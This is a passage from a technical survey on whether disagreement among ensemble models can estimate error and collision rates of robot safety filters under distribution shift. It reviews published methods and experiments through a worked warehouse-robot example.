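For distribution shift they used PACS, a dataset with the same seven classes of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. These are some of the results for networks that had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

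| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Photographs | Art | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

Jiang and colleagues say the equality approximately holds for all but three of the shifts, two of which are in the last rows of the table. Disagreement was slightly higher than error in all four tests without a shift, but lower in 11 of the 12 with one, which is the dangerous direction because it makes the networks look more accurate than they are. The networks trained on photographs disagreed less on cartoons than on art but made twice as many mistakes on cartoons, so disagreement did not even rank the two shifts correctly.

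### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theorem is circular as a practical tool. Whether disagreement equals error on new data depends on whether the ensemble is calibrated on that data, and checking the calibration requires labels for that data. Developers who have those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the note.

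Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof that makes the result less surprising. If $p_k$ is the share of members that vote for class $k$, two members agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. This would also be a member's expected accuracy if the vote shares were the true class probabilities. Expected disagreement is therefore the ensemble's prediction of its own error, and the theorem amounts to saying that this prediction is right when the ensemble is calibrated.

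The argument also holds for a single network. If the network gives "violation" a probability of 0.02, two verdicts drawn at random with that probability will differ $2\times0.02\times0.98=3.9\%$ of the time. If the probability is correct, a verdict drawn this way will also be wrong 3.9% of the time. This kind of disagreement therefore measures total uncertainty, including randomness in the outcome, not just epistemic uncertainty.

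To test whether calibration survives a shift, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. Calibration was markedly worse on CINIC-10. On both datasets it also worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, which are the inputs a developer would most want to know about. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset, so disagreement kept much of its value for ranking even though the calibration that would make it equal the error rate had failed. Kirsch and Gal note that the calibration measures don't explain this near-linear relationship.

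The theorem equates averages over many inputs and implies little about any single input. In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) compared disagreement and error on individual inputs, measuring disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities and error as the squared error of their mean. For large image classifiers, the variance roughly equaled the squared error on inputs the ensemble classified correctly, but was smaller on inputs it misclassified.

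With two classes, the second finding follows from arithmetic. Predictions between 0 and 1 with mean $\bar p$ have a variance of at most $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. If the mean prediction is 0.2 and a collision happens, the squared error is $0.8^2=0.64$, while the variance cannot exceed 0.16. When the ensemble misses a violation, the variance is always smaller than the squared error, however diverse the members are.

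### Agreement-on-the-line

Two later methods also estimate error from unlabelled data but replace calibration with other assumptions. The first, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), looks for a pattern across many models. Miller and colleagues had found that, on many benchmarks, models' accuracies in the original and shifted conditions lie on a straight line when plotted on a probit scale, which converts a percentage to the corresponding point on a normal distribution. Finding this line requires labels from both conditions. Baek and colleagues found that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree often lie on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

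The method fits the line

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement after the shift})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement before})+b$$

across pairs of models, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. It then applies the same $a$ and $b$ to each model's known accuracy before the shift. Suppose one pair of collision models agrees on 95% of dry-floor inputs and 90% of wet-floor inputs, and another pair on 90% and 80%. The line through these two points has $a\approx1.21$ and $b\approx-0.71$. A model with 93% accuracy on dry floors would then have a predicted accuracy of about 86% on wet ones. A more refined version also uses the agreement rates of the particular model in question.

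Baek and colleagues compared the refined version with plain disagreement on ten shifts. Plain disagreement's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points, depending on the shift. The refined version's estimates were off by an average of 0.3 to 5.5 points and were closer on all ten shifts. On satellite images from later years and other regions, it reduced the average error from 9.0 points to 1.3.

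The method's estimate is unreliable if the agreement rates don't lie close to a line. Checking for this correctly flagged two of the ten shifts, one involving tissue slides from different hospitals and one involving photographs from wildlife cameras, where the estimates were off by about 5 points. The evidence that the agreement line matches the accuracy line is purely empirical and covers only neural networks. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the two lines differed.

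The check does not help if the robot has no moisture sensor. If wet-floor inputs look exactly like dry-floor inputs, every pair of models agrees equally often on both. The points then all lie on the line $a=1$, $b=0$, the check passes, and the method predicts no loss of accuracy.

### Disagreement discrepancy

The second method is designed to give an upper bound on error instead of a best guess. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the original classifier on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If the critic still disagrees with the classifier on only a little of the new data, the classifier's error there is probably low.

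Let $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ be the rates at which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ disagree on the old data $S$ and the new data $T$. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h').$$

If the correct labels take the place of $h'$, the discrepancy is simply the increase in the classifier's error after the shift. That increase is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than the discrepancy the critic achieves. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error on the new data is then at most

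$$\hat\epsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}},$$

where hats mark measured values, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones. Suppose the robot's collision model has an error of 2% on 10,000 dry-floor inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of those and on 16% of 10,000 wet-floor inputs. The discrepancy is 15 points. With $\delta=1\%$ the sampling term adds 3.4 points, so the bound is 20.4%.

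The assumption is plausible if the true labels follow a fairly simple rule that was not chosen to make the classifier fail. In tests on 11 image datasets, the bound was at or above the true error in 98.9% of cases, excluding networks trained with domain-adversarial methods. Four other methods, all based on the networks' confidence, achieved this in only 12% to 30% of cases. However, the bound was a looser estimate, off by 15 points on average compared with 7 to 11 for the other methods.

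Domain-adversarial training makes a network's internal features similar on old and new data. This leaves the critic few differences to use, and the bound held in only 75% of cases that used this training. Letting the critic use the network's full set of features, instead of only its final outputs, raised the figure to 100% but made the bound looser.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) refines the method to address a weakness. When old and new inputs overlap, the critic has to agree and disagree with the classifier on the same kinds of input. *ODD* trains another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and rewards the critic less for disagreeing on new inputs that look old. Mishra and Liu report tighter bounds that remain reliable. But the method assumes that where the inputs overlap, the classifier is no less accurate on new data than on old. For a robot without a moisture sensor, the developers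 are worried about failures that violate this assumption.

The critic is trained to maximise a smooth substitute for disagreement, because a count of differing verdicts has no useful gradient. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that with more than two classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute can lead to a critic that disagrees less than it could, which would make the resulting bound too low. Their replacement found a larger discrepancy than the original substitute in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With two classes the substitutes are equivalent, so a classifier that only separates "violation" from "safe" doesn't have this problem.

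Rosenfeld and Garg found that their bound failed no more often than the chosen $\delta$. In the replication by Marchant and colleagues, both versions failed more often than that when $\delta$ was small, as it would be in a safety application. Marchant and colleagues also deliberately altered some of the new images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error, and concluded that the method's assumptions may not always hold in practice. Policy-induced shift, which also favours inputs where the model is wrong, could have a similar effect.

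The bound fails under conditional shift because Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the correct label for each input stays the same. Mishra and Liu derive a version without that assumption, but it contains an extra term that requires labels from the new data, and they set this term to zero in practice. If the wet-floor inputs have the same distribution as the dry-floor ones, any critic disagrees equally often on both. The discrepancy is then zero, and the bound stays near the dry-floor error however many collisions the water causes.

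### From classifier error to violation rate

Even a perfect estimate of classifier error is not yet a violation rate. Suppose the robot carries out a manoeuvre only when the collision model's verdict is "safe". Its violation rate is then the share of accepted manoeuvres that end in a collision:

$$V=\frac{\text{missed violations}}{\text{all accepted manoeuvres}} .$$

Classifier error counts missed violations and false alarms together, but false alarms cause no collisions. They only make the robot slower. Take 10,000 proposed manoeuvres, of which 1,000 would end in a collision, and two models that each make 500 mistakes:

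| | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | 20 | 480 |
| False alarms | 480 | 20 |
| Classifier error | 5% | 5% |
| Accepted manoeuvres | 8,540 | 9,460 |
| Violation rate | 0.2% | 5.1% |

The models have the same error, but the permissive one causes collisions about 22 times as often per accepted manoeuvre.

A shift can also change the error rate and the violation rate among accepted manoeuvres by very different amounts. Suppose a model misses 20% of violations and raises a false alarm on 3% of safe manoeuvres. If 2% of proposed manoeuvres would end in a collision, the error rate is 3.3% and the violation rate is 0.42%. If that share rises to 6% in the busy season, the error rate rises only to 4.0%, but the violation rate triples to 1.3%. Assuming independence, the chance of at least one collision in 100 accepted manoeuvres rises from 34% to 73%. An accurate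 label-free estimate of error would show only the small increase in the error rate.

If the ensemble is calibrated in the sense of the theorem, disagreement does determine the violation rate. Suppose the robot follows the verdict of one randomly drawn member. Among inputs with vote share $p$, missed violations make up $q(1-p)$ of all cases and false alarms $(1-q)p$. With $q=p$ these are equal, so exactly half of the errors are missed violations. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

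$$V=\frac{\text{expected disagreement}}{2\times\text{share of manoeuvres accepted}} .$$

For $p=q=0.1$, the formula gives $0.18/(2\times0.9)=10\%$, which is correct. When the shift raises $q$ to 0.4, neither the disagreement nor the share accepted changes, so the formula still gives 10%, although the true violation rate is 40%.

An upper bound on error is more useful here than an estimate, because it also gives an upper bound on the violation rate without the calibration assumption. Missed violations cannot outnumber all errors, so the violation rate among accepted manoeuvres is at most the error divided by the share of manoeuvres accepted. Developers can measure that share without labels. If the robot accepts 90% of wet-floor manoeuvres, the earlier bound of 20.4% on error becomes a bound of 22.7% on the violation rate. The new bound still depends on Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption about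 the critic, and it is far too loose for a system that must keep violations rare. The developers would need about 11.5 million labelled manoeuvres on dry floors and as many unlabelled ones on wet floors just to reduce the sampling term to 0.1 percentage points at $\delta=1\%$.

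## Why models trained alike can agree and be wrong

Disagreement cannot reveal the errors that all members of an ensemble make together. For an input with true violation rate $q$, the members' average squared error has exactly two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-q)^2=(\bar p-q)^2+v .$$

The variance $v$ across the members accounts for all of the error at the blind corner B but almost none in the wet aisle C. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive a similar split for a broad class of scoring rules, with a further term for the randomness the models predict. Only the bias, the gap between the average model and the truth, requires knowing the true distribution.

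Anything that shifts all the ensemble members' predictions in the same direction adds to the bias without changing the variance. For example, if a faulty bumper switch never registered light collisions, every member would learn the same low collision rate. *Position* (2025), which argues that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, shows that a shared error can also be mistaken for aleatoric uncertainty. On synthetic data with almost no noise, an ensemble with a systematic error had low estimated epistemic uncertainty and high estimated aleatoric uncertainty, because the members' noise estimates had absorbed the error.

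### Two rules that fit the same records

Suppose all the robot's records come from blind corners, where half the manoeuvres end in a collision, and the robot must now use a loading ramp. Two rules fit the records equally well, but on the ramp 10% of manoeuvres end in a collision under the mild rule and 90% under the severe one. More records from the blind corners cannot show which rule holds, as in Young's two-region counterexample, although here the outcome on the ramp is partly random.

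If the rules are equally likely, the chance of a collision on the ramp is 50%. The entropy of that prediction is $\ln 2=0.693$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Knowing the rule would reduce it to $h(0.1)=0.325$ nats, with $h$ now in natural logarithms, so the epistemic uncertainty is

$$\ln 2-h(0.1)=0.368\ \text{nats}.$$

An ensemble could represent this correctly if half its members predicted 10% and half predicted 90%.

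Young proves that good training can remove exactly this spread. The theorem covers models that learn from many simulated problems, such as thousands of virtual warehouses, half of them following each rule. For each warehouse, the model receives the blind-corner records and predicts an outcome on the ramp. The records don't reveal the rule, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 50% every time. Training is consistent if more of it brings every member closer to that best prediction. For any standard measure of disagreement $\Delta$, consistent training then gives

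$$\Delta(p_1,\dots,p_M)\to 0,\qquad\text{while the epistemic uncertainty stays at } \ln 2-h(0.1).$$

In Young's experiment with eight small networks per ensemble, a 3,000-fold increase in training reduced the mutual-information score from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

The mean prediction may still reveal the risk because it stays near 50%. A safety filter that blocks any predicted risk above 20% would therefore keep the robot off the ramp, whereas a filter that used only disagreement would not. But the mean depends on how common each rule was in training. If only 2% of the simulated warehouses followed the severe rule, every member would converge to 11.6%, and the first filter would let the robot onto ramps where 90% of manoeuvres end in a collision.

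Ten test runs on the ramp would reduce the expected epistemic uncertainty to at most $0.6^{10}\approx0.006$ nats, by Young's bound. The models' unanimous prediction of 50% wrongly suggests that the outcome is pure chance and that more data would be useless. A calibration test across all the simulated warehouses would not expose the problem either, because the collision rate on the ramp averages 50% across them, as the models predict, even though it is 10% or 90% in any single warehouse.

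Most collision models learn from one fixed dataset, which a large network can fit in many ways. Young analyses the linear case, with noiseless data and more weights than examples. Suppose a model with two weights predicts the robot's stopping distance as $w_1\times\text{speed}+w_2\times\text{moisture}$, and every training record has a moisture reading of zero. Training determines $w_1$ but leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value, because no record affects it. If the starting values have standard deviation $\alpha$, the ensemble members' predictions at a moisture reading of $z$ have standard deviation $\alpha z$.

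In general, the ensemble's variance at a new input $x_\star$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2 ,$$

where $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input that lies in directions absent from the training data. If the true weights vary with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Developers who doubled the starting weights would double the spread without learning anything new about wet floors. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 models with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and the median discrepancy was 1.9%.

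Disagreement is still somewhat useful for ranking here, because both it and the error from ignoring moisture grow with the moisture reading. But it treats all unfamiliar directions alike. A new floor colour would cause as much disagreement as water if the two readings were equally large, even though only water affects braking. Practical networks are not linear, and developers often stop training them early. Young places these networks somewhere between the two results.

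### Shared architecture and shared layers

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested whether different random seeds produce enough disagreement among graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as points on a road network or atoms in a molecule. On classic image benchmarks, an ensemble assigns about 20% more probability to the correct answers than a single network. On graph classification tasks, the gain was below 1% because the members' predictions were nearly identical. Under covariate shift, errors grew but the gain stayed below 3%.

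The members had learned nearly the same function with different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged several members' weights into one network, that network generally did worse than a single member, as one would expect if the weights differed.

They trace this partly to the architecture. A graph network computes its prediction for each point partly from neighbouring points, which makes predictions change gradually across the graph. All members fit the labelled points, so they agree there, and they have little room to diverge in between. If the fit is exact, the total variance between members satisfies

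$$V\le\frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits how sharply, on average, the members' predictions change between neighbours, and $E_{\min}$ is the least change possible for any function that fits the labels. The number $\lambda$ is larger when the graph connects the unlabelled points well to the labelled ones. If a collision model treated the warehouse as a map of connected aisles, every member would tend to predict a low value for a ramp between two safe aisles.

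Models with the same architecture don't have to agree. On a traffic-speed benchmark where lower scores are better, the ensemble scored 2.39, a constant prediction that ignores the input scored 1.37, and a Bayesian version of the same kind of network scored 1.32. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian version did better because it samples different weights around one solution, while the ensemble's members all learn nearly the same function.

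Larger networks also tend to disagree less with one another. Kirsch (2024) found this for several kinds of image model in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, and proposed that a wide network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than their parts, so if each network in effect averaged 16 independent predictors, the variance between networks would be a sixteenth of the variance between predictors. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large models into smaller, more diverse ones.

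*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the loss that better knowledge could remove into a part that shows up as disagreement between an ensemble's members and a part that the ensemble cannot detect. As language models grow, the total shrinks but the detectable share rises, so less disagreement need not mean that the ensemble misses a larger share of the uncertainty. Some of the loss remains undetectable at every size, so agreement between large models does not prove that they are right.

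Models that share layers are even more likely to agree. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examines an efficient kind of ensemble in which the members share one set of weights and differ only in how they scale each layer's inputs and outputs. On handwritten digits, four such members almost never disagreed, even on shifted images and images unlike the training data, while independently trained networks disagreed substantially.

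Another cheap design puts several output heads on one frozen, pretrained network. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) points out that the heads then have the same features, the same labels and the same training objective, so they can learn similar decisions from different starting weights. Each member has the form

$$p_m(x)=g_m(\varphi(x)),$$

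where $\varphi$ is the shared network and $g_m$ is the member's own head. If $\varphi$ gives wet and dry floors the same features, every head must give them the same prediction, even if the camera image clearly shows the water. The heads of the Robotic World Model share layers in a similar way, and reward models fine-tuned from one base start with identical ones.

### Forecasts that drift back to familiar states

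A world model makes a long forecast by using each prediction as the input for the next. If a mistake moves the forecast from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one, the ensemble members will agree from then on, even though the real robot is in a different state. For example, the forecast could turn a skid on a wet floor into an ordinary stop after a few steps, and a cost function applied to that forecast would not penalize it.

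Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, looked for this in models that compress camera images into a short internal description, called a latent state, and forecast from it. On four simulated movement tasks, they measured how much five predictors disagreed over 50-step forecasts. They measured physical error by running the same actions in the simulator and comparing the body's predicted and actual positions.

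In forecasts that started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the physical error kept growing. Disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because Berger and colleagues had chosen starting states where it was high. But that selection doesn't explain why disagreement stayed low and flat in forecasts from familiar states as errors accumulated. The models also consistently overestimated the reward of the actions they simulated.

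In a comparison model that used body positions and speeds directly, forecasts from unfamiliar states became unstable and disagreement stayed high. The evidence that latent forecasts drift towards familiar states comes mainly from two-dimensional plots, and Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured how much the reliability of this kind of uncertainty estimate depends on the actions. Five predictors shared one frozen image network and forecast the movement of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. In a further test, the correlation weakened as either the starting situation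 or the actions became less familiar.

These predictors' forecasts moved towards the training data too, but they did not show the full pattern that Vakalis had specified in advance as evidence of such a pull, so the cause of the drop is still unknown. The study also measured error in image features rather than in violations.

Other models did better on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar situations, with correlations of 0.776 for one design and 0.417 for another. Vakalis also tried combining the disagreement score with a measure of distance from the training data. This helped slightly with the original five predictors, but the same formula lowered the other designs' correlations to 0.756 and 0.388. Disagreement alone was the better default for a model on which nobody had tested the combination.

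Models in an ensemble can come to agree again far from the training data, even without repeated forecasting. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of 100 models to predict the energy of carbon structures, then stretched and compressed the structures beyond the training range. With all four of their methods for building ensembles, the spread of predictions at first grew more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept rising.

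One possible cause was that the networks' internal units had reached their maximum or minimum output and stopped responding to the input. Kurniawan and colleagues found such saturation both far from the data and close to it, so it cannot be the full explanation.

### The case for training with different seeds

Ensembles have a better theoretical justification when the data do determine the answer. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from the bootstrap, which retrains a model many times on randomly reweighted versions of its data. They prove that, with enough data, the mutual-information score of these models approaches the epistemic uncertainty of an ideal Bayesian learner. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, that uncertainty is approximately

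$$I\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)$ is the variance of the fitted prediction and shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ training examples.

The bootstrap score then splits into a part due to the reweighted data and a part due to random seeds:

$$I_{\text{bootstrap}}=I_{\text{resampling}}+I_{\text{seeds}} .$$

An ordinary ensemble varies only the seeds. On four datasets (two of photographs, one of skin-lesion images and one of news articles), the resampling part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. The ordinary ensemble's score was 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. These ratios imply that the ensemble captured roughly 54% to 78% of the bootstrap estimate. Both the ranking and the scale were much better than Young's theorems might suggest.

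The two analyses are compatible because they make different assumptions. Jain and Bates assume that some setting of the model's weights gives the true probabilities and that the data can identify it. Under these assumptions, doubling the data halves the uncertainty. The two rules for the ramp violate the second assumption because both fit every blind-corner record, so the uncertainty about the ramp is the same after a million records as after ten. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions may be unrealistic for neural networks. Their tests also used data from the same sources as the training data, so the results don't show how well the ensembles would do after a shift.

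An older result casts doubt on that case. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs on which single networks were equally uncertain. Networks in an ensemble disagreed no more on the unfamiliar inputs than on the familiar ones, though they should have if disagreement measured a lack of relevant data. The expected difference did appear in a problem simple enough for exact Bayesian inference.

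### Ways to make members differ

Bootstrap samples change which records each member learns from. This adds the uncertainty due to resampling, which Jain and Bates found to be the smaller part. In Kurniawan and colleagues' tests on familiar structures, the bootstrap's spread correlated best with the error but was often too small. They suggest the spread was too small because many training examples were successive moments of the same simulation, so each sample contained much the same information. Warehouse developers could resample whole runs instead of single manoeuvres, but that would not add any records from wet floors.

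With randomised priors, each member starts from a function drawn at random from a distribution that represents the developers' beliefs before seeing data, and training stays anchored to that function. Young cites earlier work by Osband and colleagues showing that, under these conditions, the members are samples of what an ideal Bayesian learner would believe. In the stopping-distance example, this means choosing $\alpha=\tau$, and Young's experiment confirms that the variance is correct at that setting. But $\tau$, the plausible size of water's effect on braking, is hard to choose because dry-floor records contain no information about it.

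A simpler way to widen the spread is to increase dropout, which switches off random units in the network. When Kurniawan and colleagues tried this on diamond, higher dropout widened the error bands for stretched structures but made little difference for strongly compressed ones. With 80% of the units off, the network no longer learned the relevant physics.

Separate pretraining removes the shared layers, but much of the agreement remains. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

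*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in multiple-choice legal questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. However, all the models were wrong together on only 1.6% of questions, so at least one model was right in about nine in ten of the majority's errors. Disagreement could still have been a useful warning, provided it was less common when the majority was right.

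Developers can also train the members jointly and reward them for differing. For squared error, the loss of the combined prediction $\bar f$ is

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(f_m-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(f_m-\bar f)^2 ,$$

so training that minimises it rewards spread directly. This can produce spread that has nothing to do with uncertainty. If the true stopping distance is 2 metres and two members predict 1 and 3, the combined error is zero, even though both members are wrong and their disagreement reflects no lack of data. Jeffares and colleagues called this "learner collusion" in 2023 and argued that such diversity does not carry over to new data. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), a study of decoding speech from brain recordings, reports that it did carry over to held-out data, and concludes that collusion depends on the models and the task. Success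 on held-out data does not establish that the spread is informative after a shift.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* proposes a more targeted objective, which trains the heads to agree on ordinary images and to differ on images unlike them. Given some unlabelled readings from the ramp, such an objective could keep one collision model's estimate near 10% and another's near 90%, because the blind-corner records are consistent with both. The ensemble would then disagree where its data don't determine the answer, but the size of the disagreement would still depend on how strongly the developers rewarded it.

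## Collision predictors and safety filters in changed environments

Robot experiments show which changes make the members of an ensemble disagree, and whether they disagree early enough to prevent a violation. The experiments are hard to compare because their ensembles predict different quantities, such as a collision probability, a steering angle or the next state. Some experiments measure real violations but don't change the environment.

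### The first collision predictors

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a small drone and a radio-controlled car to avoid obstacles by learning from their own collisions. The learned cost function predicted the probability of a collision from a camera image and a planned sequence of commands. To get a spread of predictions, the researchers combined bootstrapped networks with dropout left on after training, so each pass through a network gave a slightly different result.

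They added the spread to the prediction before converting it to a probability:

$$\tilde P=L\big(\bar f+\lambda\,\sigma_f\big),\qquad L(y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}} .$$

Here $\bar f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' raw outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. At the warehouse robot's loading ramp, where the five networks predicted 1%, 40%, 5%, 70% and 10%, the formula with $\lambda=1$ raises the estimate from 13% to 51%. In the familiar aisle, where the predictions were 2% and 3%, it raises the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.9%. Kahn and colleagues used raw outputs because disagreement between the networks is hard to see in probabilities near zero.

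The planner multiplied the cautious estimate by the square of the speed, so the robot slowed down where the networks disagreed. In the car experiments, this led to 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second during training, though each setting had only two complete runs.

Slowing down prevents hard crashes whether or not the disagreement is informative. Kahn and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the disagreement with a constant, which makes the robot equally cautious everywhere. In simulation, constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and a constant of 100 improved it but badly hurt performance. The disagreement must have contained some information about where the danger was. But the surroundings stayed the same throughout, and were unfamiliar only because the robot had seen little of them.

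### Faulty sensors and uncooperative pedestrians

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the design to moving pedestrians and changed the robot's observations after training. Five networks predicted the probability of a collision for each of 11 possible manoeuvres, based on the recent positions and velocities of one simulated pedestrian. Each network ran 20 times with different dropout, which gave 100 predictions per manoeuvre. The robot then chose the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

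$$200\,\operatorname{Var}(P)+25\,\operatorname{E}(P)+2\,t_{\text{goal}} ,$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of a collision and $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal.

In the tests, Lütjens and colleagues added noise to the pedestrian's position and velocity, dropped a fifth of the observations at random, or hid the position or the velocity. Their uncertainty score is the sum of the variances over all manoeuvres, averaged over time. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so with 11 manoeuvres the score cannot exceed 2.75. They compared collisions with those of a baseline trained the same way but with zero weight on the variance.

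| Condition | Uncertainty score | Share of the maximum | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 13% | About equal |
| Added noise | 0.820 | 30% | Fewer |
| Hidden velocity | 1.37 | 50% | Fewer |
| Dropped observations | 1.93 | 70% | About equal |
| Hidden position | 2.41 | 88% | Fewer |

Every fault raised the disagreement score, so the score did detect that something had changed. But the benefit did not grow with the size of the increase. With dropped observations, the score was more than five times its training value, yet the two agents collided about equally often. The baseline did take longer to reach the goal.

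One possible reason is that the robot chooses by comparing manoeuvres, so a variance that is equally high for all of them does not change the choice. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the score was even higher with the position hidden, and the penalty did help in that case.

A variance of 88% of the maximum is possible only if the average predicted chance of a collision is between about 32% and 68%, so at such high scores the mean prediction is also a warning. The baseline ignored the variance, but it saw similarly faulty inputs and probably also predicted frequent collisions.

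The weights also show how arbitrary the scale of the penalty can be. If all 100 predictions give a manoeuvre a collision probability of 1, its cost is 25, leaving aside the time to the goal. If half the predictions are 0 and half are 1, the cost is 62.5. The robot would therefore choose the manoeuvre that every prediction says will end in a collision over the one on which the predictions are split.

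Hidden and missing values mainly cause covariate shift, since they produce inputs that training never included. Noise also changes what a given reading means, because the pedestrian may not be where the sensor indicates. Lütjens and colleagues also tested pedestrians that did not make way for the robot, unlike the cooperative ones in the training data, and found that the uncertainty did not rise significantly. This change is closer to conditional shift, because the same positions and velocities now lead to different behaviour.

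They suggest that the uncooperative pedestrians may not have looked new to the networks, since cooperative ones also walk in straight lines when far away. They also raise the possibility that dropout tends to be overconfident. They give no collision count for this test, so it does not show whether the robot missed a real danger or coped with the new behaviour.

### Crashes in a new building

The published experiment that comes closest to directly testing a collision predictor in a new building used a real car. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of model on 53,018 short recorded motions from one building, then tested them on 29,138 from another with different hallways, floors and walls. Each record includes whether the car crashed. The shift is mainly covariate shift, because the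 images changed far more than the consequences of driving into a wall.

The ensemble predicted the time to a collision, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It asked a human to take over when

$$\mu-\beta\sigma<2\ \text{seconds}.$$

A larger $\beta$ prevents more crashes but reduces the share of time the car drives itself. McAllister and colleagues assumed that a takeover always prevents the crash. For comparison, they used a single network with a rule that instead subtracted an adjustable constant from its prediction.

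| Time the car drives itself | Crashes averted, ensemble | Crashes averted, single network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 81.7% | 73.9% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 50.7% |

At each level of autonomy, the ensemble missed about 30% fewer crashes than the single network. The methods differed little on the training data, so the ensemble's advantage appeared mainly in the changed environment.

Disagreement may not have produced the advantage, because the rule also uses the ensemble's mean, which is often more accurate than a single network's prediction. Testing the mean alone would separate the two effects, but the published results do not include that test. Unfamiliarity alone was a poor signal in those results. A rule that asked for help whenever an image looked unlike the training images averted only 7.6% of crashes at 90% autonomy.

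McAllister and colleagues also tested simulated cars with new wall textures and with traffic cones that had not appeared in training. A collision prediction should depend on the presence of a cone but not on wall colour. Their own method redraws an unfamiliar image as several familiar ones, then checks whether the collision predictions for them differ. It improved the trade-off between safety and autonomy in most comparisons. In the new building, though, adding it to the ensemble raised the share of crashes averted by less than two percentage points at 50% autonomy and lowered it slightly at 90%.

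### New roads and new weather

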